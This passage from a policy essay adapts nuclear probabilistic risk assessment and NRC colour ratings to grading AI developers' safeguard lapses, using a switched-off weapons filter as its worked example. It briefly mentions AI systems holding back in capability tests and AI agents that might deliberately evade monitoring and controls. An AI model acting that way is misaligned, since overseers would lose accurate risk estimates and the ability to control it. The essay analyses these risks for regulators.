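Averaged over all attackers, refusals fail 10% of the time and the filter fails 5% of the time, as in the example finding. But both fail for 2.3% of attackers (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01), compared with 0.5% if the failures were independent, because the same attackers tend to beat both.

If the developer's logs show that someone got past the filter while it was working, the estimated chance in the network that this person is skilled rises from 10% to 82%. The estimated chance that refusals also fail against them therefore rises from 10% to 46%.

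The calculation is different when engineers have switched the filter off. Everyone on that route then gets past it, so getting past it is not evidence of their skill, and refusals still fail 10% of the time. An analyst who entered "filter failed" as an ordinary observation would use 46% and overstate the risk during the lapse almost fivefold. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed rules for calculating the effect of deliberately changing a variable rather than observing it. An auditor would need that distinction in almost every finding, since most findings concern something the developer did or failed to do.

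In the network, the example's 30 days added about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year if all attackers moved to the open route, slightly less than the 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ from the simple multiplication. The rating is yellow either way, although the normal risk with every safeguard working is 4.6 times as high in the network.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose larger networks to decide when a cyber risk has become intolerable. They argue that most developers' thresholds describe a capability with little connection to evidence of harm. Using phishing as an example, they show how an analyst could break a general concern into measurable quantities. Their network can include defences as well as attacks. A regulator could set a probability above which a developer must pause deployment or undergo an audit.

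If a regulator set the limit for mass harm at 10⁻⁴ per year, the example's developer would normally be below it, at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but would exceed it, at 2 × 10⁻⁴, whenever the filter was off and every attacker used the gap. Crossing the limit would be a reason to act that day, but the finding's rating would depend on how far the developer's risk rose above its normal level and for how long.

Bayesian networks also have problems, which Jackson and colleagues list in their paper on the 22-expert workshop. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers reacting to a gap while the developer reacts to the attackers. Its probability tables grow quickly, because a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows. Nobody has the data to fill in a table that size, so experts would have to supply most of the entries.

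### Bands instead of point estimates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for rating AI risks in broad bands. Assessors consider a model's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can do in its surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. Guided by a workbook, they trace paths to harm forwards from the model and backwards from the damage. To estimate a scenario's likelihood, they multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They place the scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, which together give one of ten risk levels, and record their assumptions.

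This suits a developer that wants to search systematically for dangers it hasn't thought of. The bands are too wide for grading a lapse, because the highest likelihood in each is at least several times the lowest. In the original example, the lapse raised that year's risk from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ if all attackers moved. With a band from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the lapse wouldn't change the risk level, although the finding is yellow on the NRC's scale. The calculation also has no separate term for safeguards, so an assessor would have to include the filter's effect in the chance of misuse.

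### From uplift to a rating

The published cyber models have a similar gap. They estimate how much risk AI adds compared with having no AI, but rating a finding requires comparing the risk from an AI system with and without its safeguard. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so their models would produce the same estimate whether a developer's filter was on or off. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access, and say they left it out because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards.

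For a cyber filter, that factor might be enough. Suppose unrestricted access to a model would add $1 billion a year in damage. With the example's failure rates, an attempt gets past every safeguard 1 time in 1,000 with the filter on and 1 time in 50 with it off. If all attackers used the open route, a 30-day lapse would add about $1.6 million in damage (30/365 × 0.019 × $1 billion).

A single access factor would hide which safeguard failed, on which route and for how long. To rate the example finding, an analyst would have to put each safeguard into the chain as its own step, with a switch:

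| Step | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 10, or more if the gap attracts people |
| Share using the affected route | 5% | 5% to 100% |
| Refusals fail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Filter fails | 1 in 20 | Always |
| Monitoring fails | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5, or always if it relied on the filter's alerts |
| Attempt leads to mass harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The top two rows need a causal link from the filter's state to the attackers' behaviour. The SaferAI models lack links of this kind. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though a higher chance should attract more attackers.

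The simulation then runs twice, with the filter on and with it off, and subtracts one result from the other. Both runs in a pair must use the same draws for the uncertain inputs. Otherwise, the run with the filter on could draw a higher number of attempts, and the lapse could appear to reduce the risk.

Suppose that the number of attempts, the failure rates of refusals and monitoring, and the chance of mass harm each have a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of the invented value, and that the errors are independent. The chance of each colour, on the NRC's bands, is then:

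| Assumption about attackers | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts follow ordinary traffic | 57% | 40% | 3% | under 1% |
| All attempts move to the open route | 2% | 35% | 55% | 8% |
| Either is equally likely | 30% | 37% | 29% | 4% |

If both assumptions are equally likely, white is the most probable colour and the median estimate is also white, but the mean is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is yellow, because the small chance of a very high figure pulls it up. An auditor who published only a colour would conceal which of these measures it was based on.

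### What anyone can check

An insurer can compare a model of flood losses with records of past floods, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that such attacks happen less than about 0.3 times a year. Confirming a rate below 10⁻⁵ per year would take about 300,000 years without an attack. Nuclear engineers can't confirm the frequency of core damage this way either, but they can test the parts of their models.

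Some steps in an AI risk model can be checked in the same way. Testers can measure how often people get past the refusals and the filter, and can stage attempts to see whether monitoring staff respond in time. Controlled trials can measure how much an AI model helps novices. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before such trials, which would stop modellers from adjusting their estimates to fit the results. The trial of 153 novices was too small for a firm answer, and it covered only laboratory work, which is one stage between getting an answer from a chatbot and causing an epidemic.

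Cyberattacks are common enough to test some forecasts against real trends. One of the SaferAI models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see a rise of that size, and the model would need revision if its forecast were wrong. A correct forecast would be weaker evidence than a wrong one, because AI capabilities, defences and criminals' habits all change together. Participants in the workshop noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources, and they expected attacks made without AI to become harder to find for comparison.

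Analysts can also test whether a risk model's conclusions hold when its inputs change, or compare several risk models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order of importance. That may be enough for an auditor to rank several findings at one developer. Matching results are weaker evidence if every model relies on the same tests. If an AI system performs below its real ability in those tests, because the testers failed to elicit its full ability or because it held back, every risk model that uses the scores will understate the risk.

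The workshop experts did not agree on how much validation is enough, which kind of diagram suits which risk, or how often to update a model, though they broadly favoured updating when the evidence changes rather than on a fixed schedule. They also left open how many scenarios the models must cover. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models give only a lower bound on risk because they leave out most paths to harm. This matters less for a rating than for an estimate of total risk, because paths that the failed safeguard never protected add the same risk to both runs of the simulation and cancel out when the analyst subtracts. But if analysts overlook a path that the safeguard did protect, the rating will be too low.

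### The case against modelling, and the reply

Critics of these models argue that nobody can list all the ways a frontier AI system might fail. Jackson and colleagues add that a language model's errors can be hard to spot and its reasoning is opaque. Touzet and colleagues, who favour risk modelling, concede that developers fit AI models to data and have no complete blueprint of how they work. In the critics' view, a chain of probabilities leaves out the failure that will actually occur, and its numbers encourage people to stop looking for it. Several workshop participants were also sceptical of adding detail where data is poor. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might depend on each other, and most current models ignore all of these possible dependencies.

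SaferAI replies that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and damage stays the same, its builders have to explain why. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues also argue that building the chain of steps in a scenario is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it shows which steps no test covers.

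The objection is strongest for findings about an AI system's own behaviour. If the deficiency were weak monitoring of an AI agent that might deliberately evade its controls, analysts would have to list the ways it could do so, and a system more capable than those tested might find others. They would also have no equivalent of a world without AI from which to take a starting rate. The example finding is easier to assess because the filter is a separate program that was either on or off, the attackers are people, and the auditor is asking about a known gap. Most of the uncertainty there comes from a few quantities that are explicit in the model.

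Even for a filter, an auditor need not rely entirely on the risk model. Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine fixed safety requirements with probability estimates. An AI regulator could do the same by setting white as the minimum rating when a weapons filter was off on a route open to the public, and using the model only to decide whether to raise the rating to yellow or red.

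## How US nuclear plants came to have risk models

Most American reactors had no risk model of their own until the NRC asked for one in 1988. The first models disagreed with one another, partly for reasons nobody could explain, and the agency did not begin to colour-code inspection findings by risk until 2000. AI regulators are near the start of a similar process, since the EU and California already expect developers to assess severe risks but leave the method mostly open.

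### One study and its critics

The NRC published the first large risk model of a reactor, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees together with fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. In its executive summary, the Reactor Safety Study told the public that reactor accidents were less likely and less harmful than fires, toxic releases, plane crashes and natural disasters.

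That summary attracted much of the criticism. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The NRC later withdrew its approval of the summary (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*).

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Longstreth and colleagues, later analysis found that the 1975 study had correctly pointed to the type of risk behind the accident. The study was therefore useful for identifying what could go wrong, even though its critics were right about its error bars.

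The accident also led the NRC to set up an office to collect and review operating data systematically. In August 1985 the agency issued a policy statement on severe accidents, with a plan to examine every existing plant for weaknesses that would be cheap to fix. Congress's auditors welcomed the NRC's acceptance of risk models but warned against making them "the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions", because there was so little data on risk.

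### What each plant had to do

The NRC carried out the plan through a programme called the Individual Plant Examination, which it set out in Generic Letter 88-20, sent to all reactor licensees in November 1988. Taylor (1996), in *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*, lists the programme's four aims. Each licensee was to understand how severe accidents behave, find the most likely accident sequences at its own plant, estimate the overall probabilities of core damage and radioactive release, and reduce them where necessary by changing equipment or procedures.

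Companies could choose their method. Most chose a full Level 1 PRA, which models accidents as far as core damage, according to *Core damage frequency observations and insights of LWRs based on the IPEs*. Their analyses had to cover accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, including floods from burst pipes but not fires. In its reporting guidance, *Individual Plant Examination* (1989), the NRC asked for the results in a common format. Companies also had to list any vulnerabilities they found, with the causes and the criteria used to identify them.

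NRC reviewers assessed whether a company's method was capable of finding vulnerabilities, not whether its numbers were right. To do this, they checked that the submission was complete and that the results were reasonable for a plant of that design and history. Contractors did the basic review, and a board of NRC staff and consultants audited their work. By March 1996 the agency had finished 45 of 75 reviews. It had not been able to conclude that the submissions for the Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion plants met the letter's intent, and it extended its schedule to look at revised versions.

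In June 1991 the NRC asked for a second examination, covering fires, earthquakes, floods from outside the plant and other external events. This time it accepted a qualitative understanding of the overall probabilities. Reviewers again did not try to validate the companies' results, according to the NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002).

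### What the first models showed

The NRC received 75 submissions covering 108 reactors and summarised them in NUREG-1560, published as a draft in November 1996 and in final form in December 1997. The report matters for AI because it shows how far the models disagreed and how much the companies learned from them anyway.

#### A wide spread, only partly real

*Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, describes how core damage frequencies varied across plants. Apart from a few outliers, boiling water reactors, one of the two American types, had frequencies within a factor of ten of each other. Pressurised water reactors, the other type, had higher frequencies on average, and these varied at least as much among reactors of the same make as between makes. The NRC's study of five plants had found that the 90% uncertainty range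 for a *single* plant covered a factor of 10 to 100. Much of the difference between two plants could therefore lie within the uncertainty about either one.

Camp and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in plant design, modelling assumptions and input data, but they don't say what share came from each. The balance depended on the type of accident. When a plant loses both outside power and its emergency generators, it relies on batteries to control the remaining pumps. These last two hours at Brunswick and fourteen at Pilgrim, so the two plants really did face different risks. Taylor says that for this kind of accident, plant features generally mattered more than modelling choices.

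Modelling choices also affected the results. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, the analysts left out common-cause failures of the emergency generators, which made the generators look more reliable.

Estimates of human error varied more. At boiling water reactors, the estimated chance that operators would fail at one important action, lowering the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can deliver water, differed between plants by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even without the most extreme values. The reviewers could explain much of this by differences in the time available and the equipment involved, but not several of the lowest values. They traced the very lowest, also at Susquehanna, to the analysts' choice of method. A hundredfold spread is enough to move a rating by two colours. The finding about the broken backup pump would be green if operators failed at feed and bleed 1 time in 1,000,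 and yellow if they failed 1 time in 10.

Camp and colleagues warn that if many companies simply assume their plant is average, their human-error figures will look consistent and may all be wrong. Kukielka and Jebsen (1997), two engineers at the company that ran Susquehanna, thought the disagreement in the results was normal for the time. Commenting in a personal capacity in *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol. 1, Draft*, they wrote that the results reflected the "disparate views and multiple approaches" of analysts and the state of the art.

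#### Weaknesses found and fixed

The NRC never defined "vulnerability", so companies defined it themselves. The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*, the 1996 draft of the summary, sorts their definitions into four roughly equal groups:

| Test for a vulnerability | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Guidelines from an industry body, based on how often a type of accident occurs or its share of the plant's total | about 20% |
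| The NRC's own safety goals, such as core damage no more than once in 10,000 years | about 25% |
| Share of the plant's total risk, usually with no fixed limit | about 25% |
| No stated test | about 30% |

These tests can give opposite results. If a plant's CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and one type of accident accounts for 60% of it, that accident is a vulnerability by its share of the total, but its frequency is almost a hundred times below the limit in the safety goals. Only about a fifth of the plants reported any vulnerabilities, though nearly all the plants found something worth improving.

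At Hope Creek in New Jersey, analysts found that losing ventilation in the rooms that house electrical switchgear would eventually cut off power. The company wrote a procedure for cooling the rooms another way, and the estimated core damage frequency fell by a factor of about 100. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, a flood in the turbine building could have forced open the doors to areas with safety equipment, so the company changed the direction the doors swing. At Fitzpatrick in New York, an earlier modification had left three of four cooling loops exposed to the failure of a single electrical supply. Four companies separately reported that the seals on their main coolant pumps could leak if the seals lost cooling.

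The NRC credits the programme with safety improvements that might not have happened otherwise. Some of the fixes on its list were only under consideration, and a few problems had no proposed fix, so counting the weaknesses found would overstate how much safer the plants became. Still, to see that hot switchgear was a serious problem, the Hope Creek analysts needed only a model that traced what would fail next, not an accurate core damage frequency.

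### From finding weaknesses to rating them

A rating needs more than that, because the result has to fall in the right band. In April 1995 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff how they could judge the validity of risk models and compare one with another. Later that year, the agency issued a policy statement encouraging wider use of PRA. It also created the post of senior reactor analyst in 1995, which gave it people who could question the models before it relied on them for colour ratings.

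Dissatisfaction with how the NRC judged plants gave it a reason to go further. In 1982 social scientists hired by the agency observed that its staff's assessments of licensees were subjective. In a 1994 study paid for by the utilities, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditors made the opposite complaint, that the agency tolerated declining performance at some plants. The NRC conceded that its earlier processes had been "at times, overly subjective". Staff described the new method of rating findings by risk in March 1999, and the colour ratings came into use the following year.

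Three developments then made the plant models a firmer basis for ratings:

- The NRC built its own standardised (SPAR) models, so its analysts did not have to rely on each company's choice of method. Where two models of a plant differ, the NRC expects staff to understand the main cause before choosing a result.
- Engineers from outside a plant began to review its model, looking for the sort of omission that had flattered Susquehanna's generators.
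- Standards bodies wrote down what an acceptable model must contain. Taylor had announced in 1996 that the NRC would work towards formal standards, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first in 2002.

The colours predate that first standard. Inspectors began with the paper worksheets, and the agency improved its tools while using them.

### A modelling mandate for AI developers

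An AI regulator could similarly ask each developer to model its own service and report the result, and could then compare the reports.

| What the NRC asked of plants | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| A study of every plant | A study of every frontier developer, covering each access route |
| The frequency of core damage | How often a serious attacker gets past every safeguard |
| The most likely accident sequences | The most likely ways past the safeguards, including causes that defeat several at once |
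| A list of vulnerabilities, by the company's own definition | The same list, by a definition the regulator sets |
| A later study of fires and earthquakes | A later study of stolen weights and of AI agents that evade their controls |

The last row would need a deadline, because AI developers would be tempted to model misuse through the app, where they have data, and never get to the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained of a similar omission at nuclear plants, saying their risk studies considered only damage to the reactor core although spent fuel stored in pools was also a serious hazard.

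The regulator could also avoid the NRC's difficulty in telling real differences from differences in modelling. It would describe an imaginary developer, including its routes, safeguards and test results, and have every company's analysts model that developer as well as their own company. Suppose company A reports that attackers get past its safeguards 0.01 times a year, and company B reports 0.1. If their analysts give 0.02 and 0.2 for the imaginary developer, the whole tenfold gap probably comes from the analysts. If both give 0.02, the gap is more likely to be real, and company B would need to explain it.

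Current AI rules don't go this far. Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them. Jackson and colleagues find the same gap in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The 1988 letter also left the method open, so that freedom is not a fault in itself. But by then, thirteen years after the Reactor Safety Study, nuclear companies had an established method to choose, and they all had to estimate core damage. AI developers have neither a settled method nor a shared quantity to estimate. Ten risk models submitted to the EU's AI Office under Measure 3.3 might have no figure in common.

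### Does the comparison hold?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI developers could follow the same path. Analysts of nuclear plants could count pump failures over many years, on designs that changed slowly. The NRC took nine years to go from its letter to the final summary, and an AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period. The critics' objection that nobody can list all the ways an AI system might fail also applies here.

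The programme's first models were inconsistent and reviewers had not verified them, but they still helped nearly every company find something it could improve. An AI developer that drew its own event tree might notice that its monitoring staff depend on alerts from the filter, or that the release procedure has no step for checking that the filter is on. It could fix both problems without knowing how many people want a biological weapon.

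Much of the risk model also stays the same when the developer replaces the AI model, because the access routes, the filter, the monitoring team and the release procedure mostly stay in place. The developer would have to measure again how often refusals and filters fail, and reconsider how much the new model could help an attacker. That is a lot of work, but the developer would not have to start over, provided the regulator asks for an update with each major release and doesn't spend years reviewing a single submission.

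AI developers can collect some of the data for a risk model much faster than nuclear plants can. A plant that tests a pump every month gets twelve results a year, while a developer can run thousands of attacks against a filter in a week. Unlike pump data, though, those results go out of date when attackers learn new techniques. The number of serious attempts is much harder to obtain, and developers would have to pool what they see. The nuclear industry's records also had to be collected deliberately, and it took the Three Mile Island accident for the NRC to start doing so systematically.

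The record gives less support to the hope that a mandate for risk models would soon produce colour ratings. Companies found their weak points with models that could have been wrong by a factor of ten, enough to change a rating by one colour. The NRC did not rate findings by risk until twelve years after its letter, and then it wanted its own models. An AI regulator might start rating findings sooner because it would cover far fewer companies. It could build one standard model of routes to harm and safeguards, then adapt it to each of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

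## Cautious ratings and best-estimate ratings

Even with a standard risk model, an AI regulator would get a range of estimates for each lapse, and the range would often cover more than one colour rating. The regulator would then have to choose between a realistic estimate and a deliberately pessimistic one. For the missing filter, that choice can move the finding from green to yellow.

### One estimate, three colours

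Suppose an auditor thinks attempts probably followed ordinary traffic, but sees a one in seven chance that they all moved to the open route. The auditor also allows for threefold errors in the other four uncertain inputs. The risk then has a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. The median is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the 95th percentile is 30 times higher.

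The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln 30 ÷ 1.645, or about 2.07. The mean is e^(σ²/2), or about 8.5, times the median.

| Statistic | Added risk per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| Mean | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| 95th percentile | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The mean is a better estimate of the chance of harm than the median. If an auditor thinks a frequency is equally likely to be zero or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the chance of harm in a year is 10⁻⁵, which is the mean. An auditor who uses the mean is therefore not being cautious. The median suits someone who wants to be right about the colour more often than not, since there is a 54% chance that the finding is green.

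The mean's weakness is that it depends on the part of the range the auditor knows least about. In this example, 80% of the mean comes from the 11% chance that the finding is yellow or red. The mean also rises with the auditor's uncertainty, even if the median stays the same. It would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ (white) if the 95th percentile were 10 times the median, and 4 × 10⁻⁵ (yellow) if it were 100 times the median.

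A regulator that rates on the 95th percentile would call a finding yellow whenever the chance of yellow or worse exceeded 5%. That makes sense if missing a yellow finding is at least 19 times as bad as wrongly issuing one. A regulator may well believe that about biological weapons, but it should state the ratio it is using, because the ratio is a policy choice.

### Which uncertainty matters most

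The NRC separates randomness in the world from gaps in the analyst's knowledge. Whether anybody tries the open route in a given month is partly random, and a risk model already represents that as a frequency. The technical basis for Appendix M, the NRC's qualitative method, deals only with the gaps in knowledge, which come in three kinds:

| Kind | What the analyst is unsure about | Example at a reactor | Example for the filter |
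|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The value of an input | How often a pump fails | How many serious attempts there are per year |
| Model | Whether the model matches reality | When a part stopped working | Whether attackers look for the gap |
| Completeness | What the model leaves out | A physical process nobody can yet model | A use of the open route that nobody has thought of |

Analysts can give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution. For model uncertainty, they can run the calculation under each plausible assumption and compare the results. They can't do either for completeness uncertainty, because the missing risks are not in the model. The NRC relies partly on defence in depth to cover failures that nobody foresaw.

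Model uncertainty is the largest measurable kind of the three in the filter example. Whether attackers moved changes the answer by a factor of up to 20, while errors in the other four inputs combined change it by a factor of about nine. For frontier AI more generally, completeness uncertainty is probably the largest, especially for findings about a system that might evade its controls, because no one has a reliable list of the ways such a system could cause harm. The 95th percentile in the example is a cautious estimate only for the paths the auditor included, so it isn't an upper bound on the real risk.

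### Where the NRC allows pessimism

The NRC wants realistic inputs for findings it can model. In the 2021 edition of its technical basis for the SDP, the NRC told staff not to choose pessimistic values merely because they were unsure, when the truth could lie in either direction. It also told them not to make one input too pessimistic to offset another they believed was too optimistic. An outsider who checked either input would find it wrong.

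The NRC's standard is to rate findings on the best available information, and licensees often send new information while staff are rating a finding. The NRC's *Best Available Information Decision Guide* (2024) helps staff judge whether the new information improves on what they already know. The agency presented the guide at a public meeting, describing its contents as "considerations, not requirements", and *Change Notice 24-044* (2024) made it part of the manual that December. Staff don't have to keep refining an estimate until no doubt remains. The NRC accepts more uncertainty in a rating than in a licensing decision because a rating concerns a past deficiency that the company has usually corrected, while a licensing decision can affect a plant's risk for the rest of its life.

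Staff may set an input to its worst value to show that the input doesn't affect the colour, provided they record why. Under Appendix M, they may also use cautious assumptions to exclude colours before they weigh the qualitative attributes.

An auditor could do this with the share of attempts the filter normally misses. The worst value is zero, because losing a perfect filter adds the most risk. Using zero raises the added risk by only about 5%, which leaves the finding green if attempts followed traffic and yellow if they all moved, so the auditor can stop arguing about the filter's test results. But an auditor who tried to be cautious by assuming a bad filter would get a lower rating.

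This is one example of the NRC's warning that analysts of complex systems can struggle to tell which assumptions are conservative. Another is mistaking a local maximum, the highest result among similar cases, for the highest result overall. Assuming that all attackers moved to the open route may not be the worst case, because if the trick were that widely known, the monitoring staff would probably hear of it too. If they then missed only 1 attempt in 20 on that route instead of 1 in 5, the added risk would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is white. If 70% of attempts had moved and the staff had heard nothing, the added risk would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is yellow, so an auditor who had used the first case to rule out yellow would have been wrong.

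### Arguments for caution

The most familiar argument for cautious ratings is that some harm can't be undone, so a regulator should prefer errors that exaggerate the danger. That is a strong reason to switch a service off while a gap is open, but a weaker reason to inflate the rating of a gap that engineers have already closed, since the rating can't prevent harm from that gap. A higher rating can still make the developer look for similar gaps elsewhere. The argument applies fully to stolen weights, which remain dangerous after the developer fixes its security.

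Auditors can also rate cautiously to allow for paths to harm they have overlooked. The NRC objects to pessimistic inputs because errors can run in both directions, but overlooking a path to harm usually makes the risk estimate too low. This is a good reason for some allowance, though nobody can calculate how large it should be. A fixed minimum rating is easier to defend than a multiplier that an auditor makes up for each case.

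I think the best argument for cautious ratings is that the developer holds the traffic logs, sign-up records and test results. If an auditor gives the benefit of the doubt whenever evidence is missing, a developer that deletes its logs may get a green finding where the logs would have supported a yellow one. A cautious rating removes that advantage. The NRC formally puts the burden on its own staff, who must justify any rating above green. But NRC inspectors have a model of the plant, whereas an AI auditor would depend much more on what the developer chose to keep.

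### Arguments for best estimates

Cautious ratings can hide the worst findings. Suppose three lapses have realistic estimates of 4 × 10⁻⁶, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which would rate them white, yellow and red. If each has a 95th percentile 30 times higher and the regulator rates on that figure, all three are red. Neither the public nor the official deciding which to investigate first can then see from the ratings that the third is a hundred times worse than the first.

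The same rule would take up inspectors' time. With that spread, any lapse with a realistic estimate above about 3 × 10⁻⁸ would leave the green band, so the regulator would follow up lapses up to thirty times smaller than its threshold. The NRC says the resources it spent on further reviews were often out of proportion to the findings' final significance, and it has far more staff than the EU's evaluation unit.

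Inflated ratings may also make a developer less willing to report its own lapses after it discloses a probable green and receives a yellow. If later evidence keeps lowering ratings, the public has a reason to ignore future yellows.

### The fight over "unnecessary conservatism"

American nuclear regulators are having a related argument about how conservative their rules should be. In May 2025 an executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. On 1 July 2026 the NRC responded with a proposal on reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The proposal would also focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Nieh hoped the commissioners would review a final version around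 the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

On the same day, the NRC proposed to drop the principle that companies must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The principle reflects the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Officials told POWER and other reporters that ALARA had led to excessive caution and open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses. The proposal would replace ALARA with explicit numerical limits and keep the existing dose limits.

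The NRC's *Change Notice 26-036* (2026), issued in August, has already changed how inspectors rate findings about radioactive releases. It removed the reference to ALARA, citing the executive order.

Guerra and Khlaaf, responding to the executive order in a report for the AI Now Institute, object that no well-researched and tested alternative to these principles exists. They also argue that the government is making nuclear regulators less independent and that politics will skew the weighing of costs and benefits. They attribute much of the pressure to AI companies that want electricity for their data centres quickly.

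The NRC is right that an instruction to be cautious without a stated limit invites inconsistent judgements. But replacing it with "realistic" numbers is an improvement only if the numbers have been tested, and those for AI have not. A regulator can also be strict without distorting its estimates. If it thinks AI findings should be treated more severely, it can lower the threshold for white from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ and announce the change, so that everyone can see the added caution and argue about it.

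### Developers who assumed the worst

AI developers have already made cautious decisions about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

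Later evidence suggests that Anthropic acted early. The trial of 153 novices found no clear benefit from AI models of that generation, and Anthropic now accepts that Opus 4 fell well short of the danger level. Acting early gave Anthropic time to develop safeguards before it had models that it could not similarly show to be below that level.

OpenAI's caution about Astra proved right much sooner, as the company confirmed the model's Critical rating 25 days after saying it couldn't rule one out.

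These decisions support caution about safeguards more than caution about ratings. A developer that adds a filter too early annoys some customers but can remove it later, while a developer that is rated too harshly suffers for something that may not have been dangerous. An auditor who treats a precautionary tier as fact would also penalise the developer for being careful. In the matrix of tiers and degraded safeguards, the missing filter is rated green for a model below Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and white for one past it. If the developer adopted the CB-1 tier as a precaution, the auditor could average the two results, weighted by the chance that the model had passed the threshold. The average would be white if that chance were above about 25%.

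### A cautious rating that expires

A regulator could publish a range, "green to yellow", for the missing filter. That would be honest, but the developer would quote only "green", critics would quote only "yellow", and officials would still need one colour to decide what to do next. The regulator could instead publish one colour with a stated confidence, such as "green, with a 46% chance of white or worse". This gives readers more information, but the percentage comes from the same model and leaves out the same unknown paths to harm.

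A provisional rating with a deadline handles uncertainty better because it gives the developer a reason to reduce it. The NRC's "greater than green" rating is a precedent, although it doesn't specify which colour above green applies. If the licensee can't supply the missing information in a reasonable time, the NRC makes its final decision on the best information it has.

For AI, the regulator could start with the colour of the 95th percentile, list the evidence that might change it, and set a deadline of, say, 60 days. It would then issue a final rating based on the mean. If the developer had withheld or destroyed evidence, the provisional colour would stand. With the numbers from the worked example, the missing filter would start at yellow and could end in several ways:

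| What the auditor learns within 60 days | New mean | Final colour |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired filter finds no serious attempt in the stored traffic | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| It finds at least one | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Identity checks cut the route's share of attempts to 2% and make a mass move practically impossible | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| The developer deleted the logs on its normal schedule, before anyone knew of the gap | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
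| The developer deleted the logs after finding the gap | Not recalculated | Yellow |

An empty log lowers the estimate, but not enough to rate the finding green. Evidence about sign-up conditions can change the estimate more, so the auditor should ask for it first.

Until the deadline, the developer should have to preserve its records and check its other routes, but the regulator should not impose penalties based on a colour it expects to revise. The regulator should also publish the reason for any change, to avoid the confusion that followed Japan's revisions of its Fukushima rating. Most revisions under this scheme would lower the rating, and without an explanation they could look like concessions to the developer.

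## Whether different raters reach the same rating

A provisional yellow for the missing filter would be hard to defend if a second auditor with the same logs would have rated it green. A 2013 government report showed that the NRC's regional offices issued findings unevenly. CBS News reported that Paul Blanch, an engineer who had exposed problems in the nuclear industry, responded by calling the oversight process "totally arbitrary".

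A rating can be arbitrary because raters disagree, so that it depends on who gives it, or because they agree for no good reason. If all auditors rated findings by the day of the week, for example, they would agree, but their ratings would be worthless. Disagreement is easier to measure, because several people can rate the same findings separately and compare their ratings without knowing the true risk.

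### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two offices each rate the same 100 findings:

| | Office B: green | Office B: above green |
|---|---|---|
| **Office A: green** | 80 | 5 |
| **Office A: above green** | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 findings, which sounds good. But each office calls 85 of the findings green, and if both had picked their 85 at random, they would still have agreed on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining 25.5% they achieved:

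κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

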